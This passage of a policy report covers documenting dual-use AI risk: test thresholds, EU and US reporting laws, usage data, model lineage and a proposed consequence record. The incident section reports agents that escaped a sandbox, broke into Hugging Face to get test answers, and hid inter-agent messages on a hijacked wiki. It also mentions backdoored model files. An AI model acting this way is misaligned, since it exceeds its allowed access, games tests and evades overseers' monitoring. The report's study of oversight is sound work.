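They don't specify the thresholds, which are hard to set. Suppose Lantern's capability trigger were a rise of 3 percentage points in successful fraud requests. Lantern writes convincing messages for 9% of requests, and the developer tests it with 200 new requests after each change. Even if a change had no effect, chance would produce a rise that large about one time in six. With 2,000 requests, this would happen less than once in a thousand tests. A developer that wants a sensitive trigger therefore needs a large test.

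The developer should compare each version with the one described in the published card, as well as with the previous version. Otherwise, six updates could each add 2 percentage points without setting off the trigger, and together raise the rate from 9% to 21%.

Abraham and Bucknall also acknowledge the problem known as Goodhart's law, in which a measure becomes less reliable once people have to meet a target based on it. Lantern's developer could train its filter on the 200 scam requests in the trigger test until hardly any of them worked. The score would look excellent, but a fraudster who pretended to be from an insurance company could succeed as often as before. Abraham and Bucknall suggest changing the tests regularly or letting qualified outsiders use secret ones, but accept that neither would eliminate the problem.

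Changing the tests also makes results harder to compare. When Anthropic updated its virology test, two of its models swapped places in the ranking. A developer that introduces new questions should run the old and new versions side by side at least once, as Anthropic did. The component trigger is harder to game because it does not depend on a test score, although a company could still leave something out of the log.

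Abraham and Bucknall point out that none of this works well for open-weight models. Lantern's developer can log changes to its own app, but not the changes people make to the copies they download.

### Legal duties to write and update documents

The European Union and the US states of California, New York and Illinois now have rules on some of these documents. The state laws and the EU's AI Act are binding. The European Commission's *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025) is voluntary, but developers who sign it can use it to show that they comply with the Act. The research centre CSET (2025) reported that OpenAI, Google, Mistral and Anthropic supported the Code, while Meta refused to sign.

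| Rules | Who is covered | What they write | Who sees it | When they update or review it | Incident reports |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU Code, Transparency chapter | Developers of general-purpose models, except many free and open-source ones | Model Documentation Form | Companies that build on the model see part of it. Regulators can request the rest. | When the information changes | None |
| EU Code, Safety and Security chapter | Developers of the most advanced models | Safety framework and Model Report | The EU's AI Office, and sometimes the public in summary | After material changes, and usually every six months for the most capable models | Within 2 to 15 days, depending on the harm |
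| California's SB 53, in force since January 2026 | Developers whose models took more than 10²⁶ operations to train, with extra duties above $500 million in yearly revenue | Safety framework (large developers) and a report on each model | The public, with redactions | Framework yearly, and a report with each new or substantially modified model | Within 15 days, or 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury |
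| New York's RAISE Act, from January 2027 | Large developers with more than $500 million in yearly revenue | Safety framework | The public | Yearly | Within 72 hours |
| Illinois's SB 315, from the start of 2027 | Large developers | Safety framework | The public | Independent audit every year from 2028 | For the same kinds of incident as in the other two states |

The American Enterprise Institute's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) explains that the three state laws have a lot in common, including provisions on safety frameworks and incident reports. The New York figures come from The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* (2026). *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026), by the law firm Morrison Foerster, describes the Illinois audit requirement as the first of its kind in any state.

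The Model Documentation Form starts with the date of the last update and a version number, which would be an improvement on many model cards. Under the European Commission's *Transparency Chapter*, developers must update the form when something relevant changes and keep old versions for ten years after the model goes on the market. If a company that builds on the model needs more information, the developer normally has 14 days to provide it.

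The form also has a field for evidence that the model is authentic. A developer can enter a hash for a downloadable model, or the web address customers use to reach the model for an online service. But the address can stay the same when the model behind it is replaced, so a regulator can learn almost nothing from it about which snapshot is running. Developers don't have to share this field with companies that build on the model.

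An insurer in Madrid that built a chatbot on a commercial model could get its part of the form, but it might get nothing for Lantern. If Lantern's licence counts as free and open source, its developer is exempt from these documentation duties unless the model is advanced enough to pose what the AI Act calls *systemic risk*. The law presumes this risk when training took more than 10²⁵ operations.

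### The Safety and Security Model Report

Developers of models with systemic risk have much more to write. Under the European Commission's *Safety & Security Chapter*, they explain to the AI Office why they consider a model's risks acceptable and what foreseeable conditions would invalidate that explanation. They also include at least five random samples of inputs and outputs from each relevant evaluation. Both were among the items that Reed and colleagues could not find in any of the three company reports from 2025.

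The AI Office normally receives the report without redactions, but the public may receive very little. Developers have to publish a summary only if it is necessary for assessing or reducing systemic risks, and they can remove sensitive details. CSET criticises this limit because it greatly reduces outside scrutiny. If the public documents don't answer a question about a developer's tests, the answer may still be in a report that only the AI Office can read.

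A developer must update the Model Report when it has reasonable grounds to believe that the report's explanation has been "materially undermined". This could happen without new weights, for example if the model gains a new tool, people start using it differently, a serious incident occurs, or better tests cast doubt on the old results. If the change is deliberate, the developer must finish the new risk assessment and report before customers get the changed model. Each update includes a change log, a version number and a date, and the AI Office normally gets access within five business days.

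A developer also updates the report on each of its most capable models at least every six months. It can skip an update if the model has not changed, if it will release a more capable one within a month, or if the model is at least as safe as one already assessed. The exceptions seem reasonable because a more capable model would need its own report.

The main weakness is the word "materially". Lantern's July instructions doubled the number of successful scam messages, but the developer discovered this only because it ran a test. Without a trigger like the one Abraham and Bucknall propose for components, it might honestly have believed that nothing material had changed. California's law has a similar gap. A developer must publish a report when it deploys a "substantially modified" model, but the law sets no numerical threshold. (The report can be part of a system card, so developers don't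 need to write everything twice.)

The Code also contains a narrow version of the safe harbour. Developers promise to give selected independent evaluators free access to their most capable models and not to retaliate against the evaluators for testing or publishing, as long as they follow certain rules. Developers usually can't delay publication by more than 30 business days. These promises could help an outside group check whether a model has changed, but they don't protect an ordinary customer who runs the same tests.

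### When an incident has to be reported

An incident may be the first sign that a model's documents are wrong. Commitment 9 of the Code sets deadlines for the initial report on an incident, which run from when the developer learns that its model was or may have been involved.

| What the model led to | Deadline |
|---|---|
| Serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure | 2 days |
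| A serious cybersecurity breach, including theft of a model's weights | 5 days |
| A person's death | 10 days |
| Serious harm to health, fundamental rights, property or the environment | 15 days |

The developer describes the harm, the victims, the chain of events and its response. It updates this information at least every four weeks until it has resolved the incident, then submits a final report within 60 days. On 4 November 2025 the Commission published a template with matching fields, according to Digital Policy Alert's *European Commission published reporting template for serious incidents involving general-purpose AI models* (2025).

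Two incidents in 2026 tested these rules. In July, OpenAI was measuring the hacking skills of agents built on GPT-5.6 Sol and an unreleased model. It had switched off the usual safety classifiers and confined the agents to a computing environment without internet access. They escaped through a previously unknown software flaw, then broke into Hugging Face's systems to get the answers to the test.

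*When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory* (Arnold and Llerena, 2026) explains why OpenAI may have had no duty to report this to any of the three states. The state laws define a "critical safety incident" using the same four categories. Three of the categories require actual harm, such as bodily injury, and nobody was hurt. The fourth covers a model that deceives its developer to get around controls, but only if the test was not designed to elicit this behaviour and the incident demonstrates a materially higher risk of catastrophe.

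It is debatable whether the agents deceived anyone or simply used every available method to finish their task. The condition about catastrophe is even harder to meet, because a break-in with limited financial damage is much less severe than mass injury. Arnold and Llerena object that a developer may need to investigate an incident to decide whether it meets these conditions, although a report is supposed to prompt that investigation. They would require developers to report unexpected events that reveal dangerous capabilities or failed safeguards, even if nobody was harmed. They also want more detailed reports, because the current laws require little beyond a date and a short summary.

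*California's first AI safety law didn't cover the first rogue AI hacks* (Pho, 2026) reports that Scott Wiener, who wrote the law, SB 53, considers its failure to cover the hacks a mistake. OpenAI did tell the public and the EU's AI Office about the breach. *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting* (Herbosch, 2026) argues that the breach was reportable under European law but that similar incidents in future may not be.

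In the other, less dramatic incident, OpenAI's agents took over an abandoned German-language wiki and used it for two months to pass messages to each other, in about 18,000 posts. TNW's *OpenAI has filed an EU incident report on the hijacked German wiki* describes how outside researchers discovered this. OpenAI confirmed the incident on 5 September 2026 and has sent the Commission a report. The Commission would not say when it was sent, so outsiders can't judge whether OpenAI met the AI Act's requirement to report "without undue delay".

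It is also unclear which deadline would apply. The agents stole nothing, and nobody has demonstrated any measurable harm, so the incident does not clearly fit any row of the table. TNW points out another gap, since the relevant duties begin when a company places a model on the market. OpenAI had never released the model it held mainly responsible for the Hugging Face breach.

Shorter deadlines would not have solved the problem with the wiki, because the reporting period starts when the developer becomes aware of an incident, and outside researchers found this one first. A developer that monitors its agents poorly may therefore have fewer incidents to report than one that monitors them well, so a short list of incidents may reflect poor monitoring rather than safety.

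### Enforcement so far

Since August 2026, the Commission has been able to fine developers, demand documents, test models and order changes (WSGR Data Advisor, 2026). The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August, with additional questions for developers of the most advanced models. Mätzler, a lawyer who represents developers, describes the requests as a clear change from the previous year's cooperative approach (*Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*). The office has also opened channels for complaints, whistleblowers and companies that build on other developers' models.

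A European Commission spokesman said on 11 September that the Commission could restrict, withdraw or even recall models in extreme cases (Cornelißen, 2026, *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf*). The maximum fine is 3% of worldwide turnover, which would be $300 million for a developer with a turnover of $10 billion. In New York, the maximum for a first violation will be $1 million.

The Commission may not be able to check all these documents. *Brussels responds to explosion of AI risks with a new team* (McNeil, 2026) reports that the new enforcement team has 38 people. When the Code came out, the experts who led the drafting of its safety chapter wanted 100 people in the AI safety unit alone. They had expected only about 5 to 15 companies to be covered, but warned that hundreds of models could pass the training threshold within a few years. A single Model Report may run to hundreds of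 pages, and each material change produces another version.

California may add to its rules. On 18 November 2026, the governor's office announced next steps on mandatory safety standards and oversight in *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (2026).

### Risk reports that cover every model

A company can also report at regular intervals instead of waiting for a launch or a major change. In version 3.0 of its Responsible Scaling Policy, which took effect in February 2026, Anthropic (2026) committed to quantifying the risk across all its deployed models in *risk reports* published every three to six months. It can also update its assessment of an individual model between reports, and it refined the rules for these updates in May.

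A single report on all of a developer's models can include risks that separate system cards miss. Someone planning an attack could use a new model for research and an older one, with weaker safeguards, for the step the new model refuses. The developer can also consider how its monitoring and security protect every model, instead of repeating the description in each card.

Regular reports may also be more careful. Arnold and Llerena cite METR's argument that periodic reporting removes an incentive to rush an assessment before a launch. But a developer can release more than one model in the six months between reports. Anthropic published the system cards for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Opus 5.5 three weeks apart, so readers also need the system cards and updates published between reports.

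Anthropic redacts sensitive details from the public versions of its risk reports. In April 2026 it gave its Long-Term Benefit Trust, which elects most of the company's board, the power to request an outside review of a report. The trust must also approve Anthropic's choice of reviewers. Outside reviewers can see material that the public can't, so they could notice if a redaction hid a weak argument as well as a dangerous detail.

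Anthropic is still assessing itself in these reports. It decides which evidence to include, estimates the risk and proposes the reviewers, and an outside review is not automatic. The Commission, by contrast, can run its own tests on the model and demand documents that a developer did not choose to provide.

Anthropic's earlier record gives reasons both to trust self-reporting and to doubt it. In 2024 the company reviewed its own compliance and disclosed that it had finished one set of evaluations three days late and that some tests had lacked basic methods for getting the best performance out of a model. Outsiders would probably never have discovered either problem. But Anthropic also judged for itself that the shortcomings posed minimal risk, and it extended the interval between evaluations from three months to six. It explained that rushed tests are worse tests, which is plausible, but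 a company that simply wanted less work could have given the same explanation.

The standards in the policy can change along with the models. Anthropic issued four versions of the policy between February and May 2026. The last one revised the threshold for help with new chemical and biological weapons, which Anthropic's September system cards call "CB-2". Anthropic publishes a change log and, for most revisions, a marked-up copy showing the edits. A reader who finds "below the threshold" in reports from both April and September should check that copy before concluding that the risk has stayed the same.

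## Finding out how a released model or paper is used

A system card can be accurate and up to date without showing how people use the model. Lantern's card reports that testers obtained 87 convincing scam messages from 200 requests, but not whether any fraudster has sent one. The developer has to look for that evidence after release, and what it can find depends on what it released. It can read the logs of its own app, but it gets none from people who downloaded the weights, although it can see what some of them publish. Even less evidence is available for the persuasion dataset Sway, mainly the papers and patents that cite it.

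### Usage data held by providers

A company that runs a model on its own computers can see what people ask for and what they get. Pratt and Tanjaya recommend four ways of sharing this information in *Documenting the Impacts of Foundation Models*, a report for the non-profit Partnership on AI. They developed the list with working groups and a workshop, then looked for companies that already used these methods.

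| Practice | What the provider would share | What Pratt and Tanjaya found |
|---|---|---|
| Usage information | Use by country, sector and purpose, total chat time, and products that other companies have built on the model | Little sharing, with Anthropic's reports as an early exception |
| Research on effects on society | Measures of the effects on jobs and the environment, and of how people encounter synthetic media | Mostly the work of universities, civil society and watchdogs |
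| Incidents and policy violations | Summaries of both, and what the company did about them | Providers of hosted models watch for abuse but seldom publish summaries |
| User feedback | The main kinds of complaint, problematic exchanges about crime, and any follow-up | Many ways to complain, but few summaries of the complaints |

The first and third practices are the most useful for tracking dual use. A breakdown by purpose could show that people have started using a model to write messages from banks, which a count of users would not. Feedback helps less, since a fraudster who gets a good scam message has no reason to complain, and the person who receives it may not know a model wrote it.

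Providers can also survey their users, let trusted outsiders analyse activity logs, or watermark a model's output and look for the watermarks elsewhere. Outsiders sometimes collect conversations themselves, as WildChat did with ChatGPT. Such a collection can reveal common uses, but careful criminals are unlikely to agree to share their chats.

Companies use software to sort conversations because nobody can read them all, but this makes rare uses easy to miscount. Suppose Lantern's app handles 2 million conversations a month, of which 1,000 are attempts at fraud. A classifier catches 800 of the attempts but also wrongly flags 0.5% of the other conversations, or 9,995. If the developer published the total of 10,795 flags as "attempts at fraud", it would overstate the number of attempts more than tenfold. Staff could correct most of this error by reading 500 of the flagged conversations. If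 they judged 37 to be fraudulent, the estimate would fall to about 800. That would still leave out the 200 attempts the classifier missed, and staff could estimate those only by looking for fraud among the unflagged conversations.

Even a correctly sorted conversation shows only what someone asked for. A request for a fake bank message could come from a criminal or from a bank that trains its staff to recognise scams. Once the user copies the text elsewhere, the developer can't see whether anyone received the message or lost money.

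Another company may also hold the evidence a developer needs. The insurer that runs its claims chatbot on Lantern knows what its customers ask, but privacy rules or a contract may prevent it from telling Lantern's developer. Pratt and Tanjaya write that companies engage in "finger-pointing" because no standard settles who should document what. They recommend publishing combined figures that don't identify anyone and giving researchers more detailed access under agreed conditions.

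### What companies disclose about usage

The Foundation Model Transparency Index measures how much the large developers make public. The latest edition, *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025), scored 13 companies on 100 indicators worth one point each, ranging from training data to the effects of a released model. Two people scored each answer separately and agreed 89.4% of the time. They settled the rest by discussion, and the companies could object.

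The average score fell from 58 in 2024 to 40 in 2025. The drop is a poor measure of how much less companies disclosed, because the researchers changed all but nine of the indicators and made several of them stricter. For example, a company could previously earn a point for describing a few of its model's abilities in general terms, but in 2025 it had to list the abilities it had specifically trained the model to have.

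The group of companies also changed. The four newcomers (DeepSeek, Alibaba, xAI and Midjourney) scored between 14 and 32, and without them the 2025 average would have been about 49. Stanford CRFM's results page, *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025), reports that 30% of the companies contacted agreed to submit their own information, down from 74% the year before. For the rest, the researchers had to search public documents and could have missed something.

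Some of the decline was real, however. AI21 Labs published its energy use and carbon emissions in 2024 but not in 2025, even though it had the third-highest score that year.

In 2025, the 13 companies earned an average of 25% of the points for usage data and 29% for impact, which covers who uses the model and in which products. Six earned nothing for usage data, and none published detailed statistics on how much people used its main model, though all 13 published rules on what people may use their models for. A reader can therefore usually find out that a developer forbids fraud, but not how many people attempt it.

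Even a high score may not help that reader, because the researchers award some points to a company that admits it lacks the information and names whoever has it. The company Writer, which sells to businesses, earned every point for usage data while disclosing that it lacks important information about how its customers use its models. It deserves credit for the disclosure, but an outsider still can't learn much about misuse from it.

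Wan and colleagues also used an AI agent to search for information on the six companies that had not submitted any. The agent found relevant material that the human team had missed on 3 to 14 indicators per company, covering policies, usage and other matters after release, though people still had to discard irrelevant results. Information on use seems to be scattered across many web pages, so someone who reads only the system card may wrongly conclude that a company has published nothing about it.

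The 2025 edition appears to be the latest as of early December 2026. *What Carries Forward?* (2026), an audit of training disclosures whose search ended in late August, still used 24 indicators from it.

### Misuse reports by developers

OpenAI, Anthropic and some other developers also publish reports on people they have caught misusing their models, such as Anthropic's account of the largely automated cyberattacks of 2025. A detailed case can establish that a kind of misuse happens and show how it works. It can't show how common it is, because the company chooses which cases to publish and can choose only from those it noticed.

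The total number of banned accounts can easily mislead. Suppose Lantern's developer bans 400 accounts for fraud in one quarter and 900 in the next. Of those 900, a new filter caught 300 that the old one would have missed, and a single gang opened another 250 to replace accounts that had been closed. Without those two groups, the total would be 350, slightly fewer than in the first quarter. A newspaper could accurately report that bans had more than doubled, and its readers would probably conclude that fraud had too.

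The developer could prevent this by publishing the number of separate groups as well as accounts, and by noting any change in its detection methods. It should also define what it counts, because a total that combines blocked requests, banned accounts and thefts by gangs is of little use.

Companies have good reasons to leave out some details. Describing the prompts exactly could help other criminals, and explaining how the company noticed the misuse could help them avoid detection. Victims may not want anyone to know what happened. But a company also has an interest in publishing the cases it stopped early and leaving out the embarrassing ones. Lantern's developer could address the suspicion that it had done this by stating how many confirmed cases it left out and why, which would not reveal how to commit fraud.

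It could also report who noticed each case first. If the developer's own monitoring found nine out of ten, the monitoring may be working well. If banks and the police had to report most of them, there are probably many more that nobody has reported. Companies rarely face pressure to publish such figures. The Transparency Index has separate indicators for how a company enforces its usage policy and how often, but a company that doesn't disclose how often loses only one point out of 100.

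### Incident databases

Public incident databases include cases that no developer chose to publish. Anyone can submit a report to the AI Incident Database, which Partnership on AI helped to found. Editors check that the report, usually a news story, describes harm or a near miss involving an AI system. They then open a new entry or add the report to an existing one, so that fifty articles about one fake video count as a single incident. The OECD's monitor relies much more on software, which scans news worldwide and groups the stories it classifies as incidents or hazards.

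Software can cover far more news stories than human editors can, but editors can examine doubtful cases more closely, and software may count an article that only warns about fraud as a report of actual fraud. Both collections rely heavily on journalists, so using them together does not remove the bias towards newsworthy cases.

Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) notes that documented incidents are increasing. AI could be causing more harm, or journalists could be paying more attention to it. The number of incidents per user could even be falling. If incidents doubled while the number of users tripled, for example, the rate would fall by a third.

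These databases are also a poor way to find out how a particular model is used. When a newspaper reports that criminals used AI to write text messages, the reporter seldom knows which model they used. A search for "Lantern" could return nothing even if Lantern had written every message. Its developer would learn more by searching for bank scams, studying how they worked and testing whether Lantern would help with the same steps.

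Better reporting would make such searches involve less guesswork. Pratt and Tanjaya found that developers handle ordinary security flaws fairly uniformly, but that there is little shared infrastructure for reporting AI incidents. Some reports now go to regulators under the laws described in the previous section, but the public may never see them.

### Family trees of open-weight models

People who upload a modified open-weight model to Hugging Face can add a tag that names the original. Laufer, Oderinwale and Kleinberg (2025), in *Anatomy of a Machine Learning Ecosystem*, collected these tags and other data for 1.86 million models and used them to draw family trees. The descendants include fine-tuned models, copies at lower numerical precision, adapters (small add-on files that change a model's behaviour) and mergers of several models.

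IBM's Granite 3.1, for example, had 146 descendants when the researchers collected the data. Of its 18 children, five were fine-tuned and the others were lower-precision copies. Only two of the 18 had children, but the tree still reached five generations. Some other families were nearly 40 generations deep.

A developer can use such a tree to find out what people have done with its model. If somebody uploaded a version of Lantern trained to stop refusing requests, and tagged it properly, the developer could find it within minutes and see how often people had downloaded it, but not what they wanted it for.

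Laufer and colleagues found that a derived model's card was on average about half as long as its parent's, a loss of around 5,000 characters. About 30% of derived models had cards containing a phrase such as "automatically generated". These phrases appeared only for fine-tuned models and adapters, which suggests that the tools people use to make them also write the cards. A tool can record the training settings, but it can't detect that the new model is better at writing scam messages than the old one.

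Length is an imperfect measure, because a short card can link to a complete one. The changes in licences are harder to excuse. Across 320,065 links between parents and children, about 15% of the children had a different licence from their parent, often a more permissive one. When a child dropped Google's Gemma licence, which forbids certain uses and requires people to pass on its terms, it most often switched to the Apache 2.0 or MIT licence, which have no such restrictions. Someone who downloads a grandchild of a model may therefore never see that the original licence forbids a use. The ban may still apply legally, but it does little to stop people who don't know about it.

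Family trees also miss a great deal. They include only relationships that people have declared, and the researchers treated different sizes of the same model as separate families if their developer had uploaded them separately. The trees leave out private copies, and someone who modifies Lantern to commit fraud has no reason to upload the result or tag it accurately.

### Following models into other software

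A model can also spread when programmers build it into their software, even if nobody makes new models from it. In *Vulnerable Models in the AI Supply Chain*, Nguyen, Le and Babar (2026) traced 16,977 models on Hugging Face that a public security database had flagged for faults in their files, not for misuse. For example, some files could run hidden code on the computer of anyone who opened them, and others contained a "backdoor" that changed the model's answers when a particular input appeared.

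The researchers searched for the models' exact names in public code on GitHub. They also looked for software packages from the same projects, fine-tuned descendants, and apps hosted on Hugging Face.

| Where they looked | Flagged models found there | How far they had spread |
|---|---|---|
| Code on GitHub | 3,757 (22.1%) | 21,313 mentions in 5,040 projects |
| Software packages | 68 (0.4%) | 185 packages |
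| Fine-tuned descendants | 136 (0.8%) | 419 descendants |
| Apps on Hugging Face | 657 (3.9%) | 1,239 apps |

A mention in code does not prove that anyone runs the model. The most-mentioned model, with 976 mentions, was a tiny one that Hugging Face had made for automated tests. Nguyen and colleagues therefore excluded test files and examined a smaller set of programs more closely. They found 554 places where a program loaded a flagged model in a way that could trigger its particular fault. In 553 of them, the program had no safeguard against the fault, or the programmer had left the safeguard off.

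The most popular flagged model outside testing was a small one that judges whether a text sounds positive or negative. It appeared in 449 projects and 82 apps and had 24 descendants. Only four of these had moved to a safer file format, and the database had not scanned most of the others. Across all the families, 43 of the 419 descendants had their own flags, but the number with inherited faults could well be higher.

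The warnings were public, yet they seem not to have reached many of the people who needed them. Nguyen and colleagues blame this partly on missing links between the systems involved. Programmers often get an automatic alert when they add a faulty software package to a project, but not when they add a faulty model. Some programmers may also have added the model before the warning appeared, which the totals don't show. A warning about misuse would not trigger an alert either. If Lantern's developer discovered in June that the model was unexpectedly good at fraud and updated the card, few of the people who had built the model into their products in May would find out.

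The developer could use the same searches to list projects and contact their owners. The list would miss programs that download Lantern from another website or keep the name in a separate settings file, and the researchers expect that their own counts are too low for similar reasons. It would also miss private code, where deliberate misuse is most likely to be, so the searches are more useful for warning honest users than for finding deliberate misuse.

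### Tracing papers through patents

Inventors sometimes cite papers in patents, which makes it possible to trace some uses of a paper without download tags or activity logs. Kalluri, Agnew and colleagues used these citations to study computer vision, which teaches machines to interpret images, in *Computer-vision research powers surveillance technology*, published in *Nature* in 2025. According to Scimex's *Big Brother IS watching you!*, they collected more than 19,000 papers from a long-running conference and more than 23,000 patents that cited them.

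The researchers read a random subset of 100 papers and patents in detail. According to Nature Asia (2025), 90% of these papers and 86% of the patents involved extracting data about humans. The sample is small, but even if only 50 of the documents were papers, a result of 90% would mean that the true share was very probably above three-quarters. The researchers also counted the papers linked to surveillance technology patents, and found a fivefold increase between the 1990s and the 2010s. Since this is a number of papers and not a share, some of the increase may reflect the growth of the field.

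The first two percentages measure how much of the field deals with people. Software that helps a driverless car avoid pedestrians also has to extract data about humans, but few people would call that surveillance. The link to surveillance therefore depends on what the patents describe.

In an earlier version of the study, Owens, Soldaini, Birhane and their co-authors (2023) note that most of the papers and patents they examined openly described this ability to extract human data. But authors often called people "objects", so a search for only words like "person" or "face" would miss some relevant documents. Anyone tracing a paper this way should read at least a sample of the patents instead of relying on keywords.

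A patent can cite a paper that the inventor never used. Inventors often cite earlier work to explain how their invention differs, and patent examiners can add citations that the inventor had never read. Many patents also never become products. If a company patented software for persuading customers to keep their subscriptions and cited Sway, Sway's team would know that someone had connected the dataset with that purpose. To show that the company had used the data, the team would need further evidence, such as a description of how the company trained the software.

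The absence of a citation proves even less. Companies can keep their methods secret instead of patenting them, and patent applications usually stay confidential for 18 months, so the team could find nothing for the first two years even if several companies were already using Sway. The team may eventually learn of some commercial and government uses from patents, but it is very unlikely to find fraud this way, because criminals don't patent their methods.

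## Keeping a record of dual-use consequences over time

Activity logs, incident databases, model family trees and patents each show some of a model's uses, but usually to different people and months apart. A *consequence record* would collect this evidence in one dated log of the harmful and protective uses that follow a paper or model release. The design combines existing proposals and is not an established standard, so nobody knows yet how well it would work.

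Several kinds of document already contain part of what a consequence record would. Risk cards have a space for real-world harm, but Derczynski and colleagues advise against naming the model in the examples. A risk register lists owners and review dates, but it covers one organisation's products and outsiders seldom see it. Incident databases contain dates and sources, but often nobody knows which model was involved. A consequence record would name one artefact (a particular paper, dataset or model) and follow it.

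### The fields

| Field | What the keeper writes | Existing model for it |
|---|---|---|
| Artefact and snapshot | The exact paper, dataset or model version | Snapshot names and hashes |
| Misuse foreseen at release | The warnings published on release day, copied word for word | Model cards and ethics statements |
| Dated event | What happened, when it happened, and when the keeper learned of it | Incident databases |
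| Source | Who reported the event, what interest they have in it, and who has confirmed it | Incident databases |
| Causal link | How strongly the evidence connects the artefact with the event | Drug safety |
| Without the artefact | What the same person could have done with older tools or their own skills | Marginal risk |
| Protective uses | Harm that people prevented with the artefact | Reports on the effects of released models |
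| Response | What the developer or anyone else did, and whether it worked | Risk registers |
| Next review | A date and a named person | Risk registers |

The keeper of the record should never edit its entry on foreseen misuse. Otherwise a developer could add "bank scams" to the model card after the first scam and appear to have predicted it.

The record of an event needs both the date it happened and the date the developer learned of it, because the second may be much later. If a fraudster used Lantern in May and the developer learned of it in November, a reader who saw only the later date might blame a version released in August.

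A review that finds nothing is also worth recording, for example as "1 June 2027: searched new patents and two fraud forums, found no use of Sway". Without an entry, readers can't tell whether the team found nothing or forgot to look.

The keeper should preserve old entries when the evidence changes. *MERCI Cards* (Komarla and Szymanski, 2026) proposes a similar practice for teams that use language models in high-stakes work such as criminal justice. The team issues a new numbered card after each round of changes and writes down the reason for every choice. If a consequence record did the same, a reader could see, for example, that the keeper raised a grade from "possible" to "probable" in March because a bank had supplied new evidence.

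### Grading the causal link

Drug safety staff face a similar problem when a patient falls ill after taking a medicine. They can use the WHO-UMC system, named after the World Health Organization and its monitoring centre in Uppsala, which has six grades for the connection between the medicine and the illness. The right-hand column shows one way a record keeper could adapt these grades.

| Grade | For a medicine | For a model, dataset or paper |
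|---|---|---|
| Certain | The timing is plausible, nothing else explains the reaction, it eases when the patient stops the medicine, and it is a distinctive kind of reaction. If necessary, it returns when the patient takes the medicine again. | Logs or seized files show that the person used this snapshot, and the harmful material matches its output. |
| Probable | The timing is reasonable, other causes are unlikely, and the reaction eases when the patient stops. | There is good evidence of use and no sign of another tool. The activity stopped when the developer closed the account. |
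| Possible | The timing is reasonable, but an illness or another medicine could explain the reaction. | The person had access to the artefact, but could have got the same material elsewhere. |
| Unlikely | The timing is improbable, and there is another plausible cause. | The person had prepared most of the attack before the artefact came out. |
| Conditional | Someone is still gathering or examining the necessary evidence. | The developer is still searching its logs. |
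| Unassessable | The evidence is incomplete or contradictory, and nobody can improve it. | A news story mentions "AI", and the reporter doesn't know which model. |

Most reports about medicines are rated "possible" or "probable", so an assessor starts with one of these, checks whether the case meets its criteria, and moves up or down a step if it doesn't.

Suppose a bank tells Lantern's developer about 45 scam messages that reached its customers on 5 October. The developer finds the same wording in a conversation from 3 October and closes the account, and the messages stop. The case starts as "probable". The keeper can raise it to "certain" because the match is exact and the text has no other plausible source.

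A prediction in the model card should not raise the grade. The WHO-UMC system gives previous knowledge a smaller role because drug safety staff particularly want to find unexpected reactions. The same reasoning applies to misuse that a developer did not foresee.

The analogy with medicine fails in the Lantern case because the harm might have happened anyway. If a medicine caused a rash, the patient would normally not have had the rash without it. Lantern certainly wrote the scam messages, but the fraudster might have sent equally good ones using the older open-weight model mentioned in Lantern's card. The record therefore needs a separate field for what the person could have done without the artefact.

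Withdrawal is also less informative. A patient who stops taking a medicine does not secretly look for a substitute, while a fraudster with a closed account probably will. If the scams continue, Lantern may still have written the first batch. Nobody can withdraw downloaded weights at all, and deliberately giving a fraudster access again to see whether the scams return would be indefensible. (Doctors rarely repeat a suspect medicine either, for ethical reasons.)

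A rating of "Certain" will be rare for language model misuse, especially with open-weight models, because attackers hide what they used and a scam message seldom contains any sign of which model wrote it. Drug reactions are easier to trace, since patients usually want their doctor to find the cause and some reactions are distinctive enough to point to a particular medicine.

According to WHO-UMC, its causality grades can't prove a connection or accurately measure how likely it is, even for medicines. Someone keeping a record of harms from language models therefore shouldn't convert "probable" into 75% and multiply it by the number of victims.

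### From Claude Mythos Preview to Claude Fable 5

Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview on 7 April 2026 but considered its hacking ability too dangerous for a public release. It gave the model to about 50 organisations through Project Glasswing, a programme for finding and fixing flaws in important software before attackers have similar models. The foreseen misuse was that attackers would find such flaws and write *exploits*, which are working methods of breaking in through a flaw. *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities*, from the British government's AI Security Institute, supports this concern, reporting a significant improvement over earlier models in simulated multi-step attacks.

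The first harmful entry could have the same date as the model's announcement. Fortune (2026), citing Bloomberg, reported that a handful of people in a private online chat gained access to the model that day, partly because one of them worked for a contractor. The record keeper would grade any harmful consequence "conditional" while trying to establish what the group did with the model, because access alone isn't harm.

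There is more evidence of protective uses. Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026) reports that by 22 May, the company and its partners had found more than 10,000 flaws of high or critical severity. Mozilla fixed 271 flaws in one version of its Firefox browser, over ten times as many as it had found in an earlier version with an older Claude model. At a partner bank, the newer model helped stop a fraudulent transfer of $1.5 million. Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026) reports that the company extended the programme to about 150 more organisations in June.

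These defenders might have found many of the flaws without Mythos Preview. Epoch AI's *Are Mythos’ cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026), a review of the public evidence, separates the ability to find flaws from the ability to exploit them. The reviewers combined about fifteen benchmarks, most of which tested exploit writing, and estimated that the model was about seven months ahead of the trend, with a plausible range of three to 13 months.

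The evidence on finding flaws was less clear. Among 21 large organisations, the number of serious flaws published in May was more than three times the 2025 level. But Project Glasswing included up to $100 million in credits for using the model, so some of the increase may reflect more searching. The maintainers of curl, a widely used and heavily audited program for transferring data, had reportedly already tried several AI scanners. Mythos Preview found one minor flaw in curl and raised four false alarms.

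Epoch AI also gives a good reason for recording which snapshot was tested. Some people saw little difference between Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 because they were looking at tests of an early internal version, which was much weaker than the version the partners received in April.

On 9 June, nine weeks after the announcement, Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 to the public. It is the same model as Claude Mythos 5, the successor to Mythos Preview that Project Glasswing's partners received, but with more safeguards. Classifiers send requests about cybersecurity, biology and chemistry to a weaker model, Claude Opus 4.8. At launch this happened in fewer than 5% of sessions. Fable 5 has different users and safeguards from Mythos Preview, so it needs its own record, linked to the earlier one.

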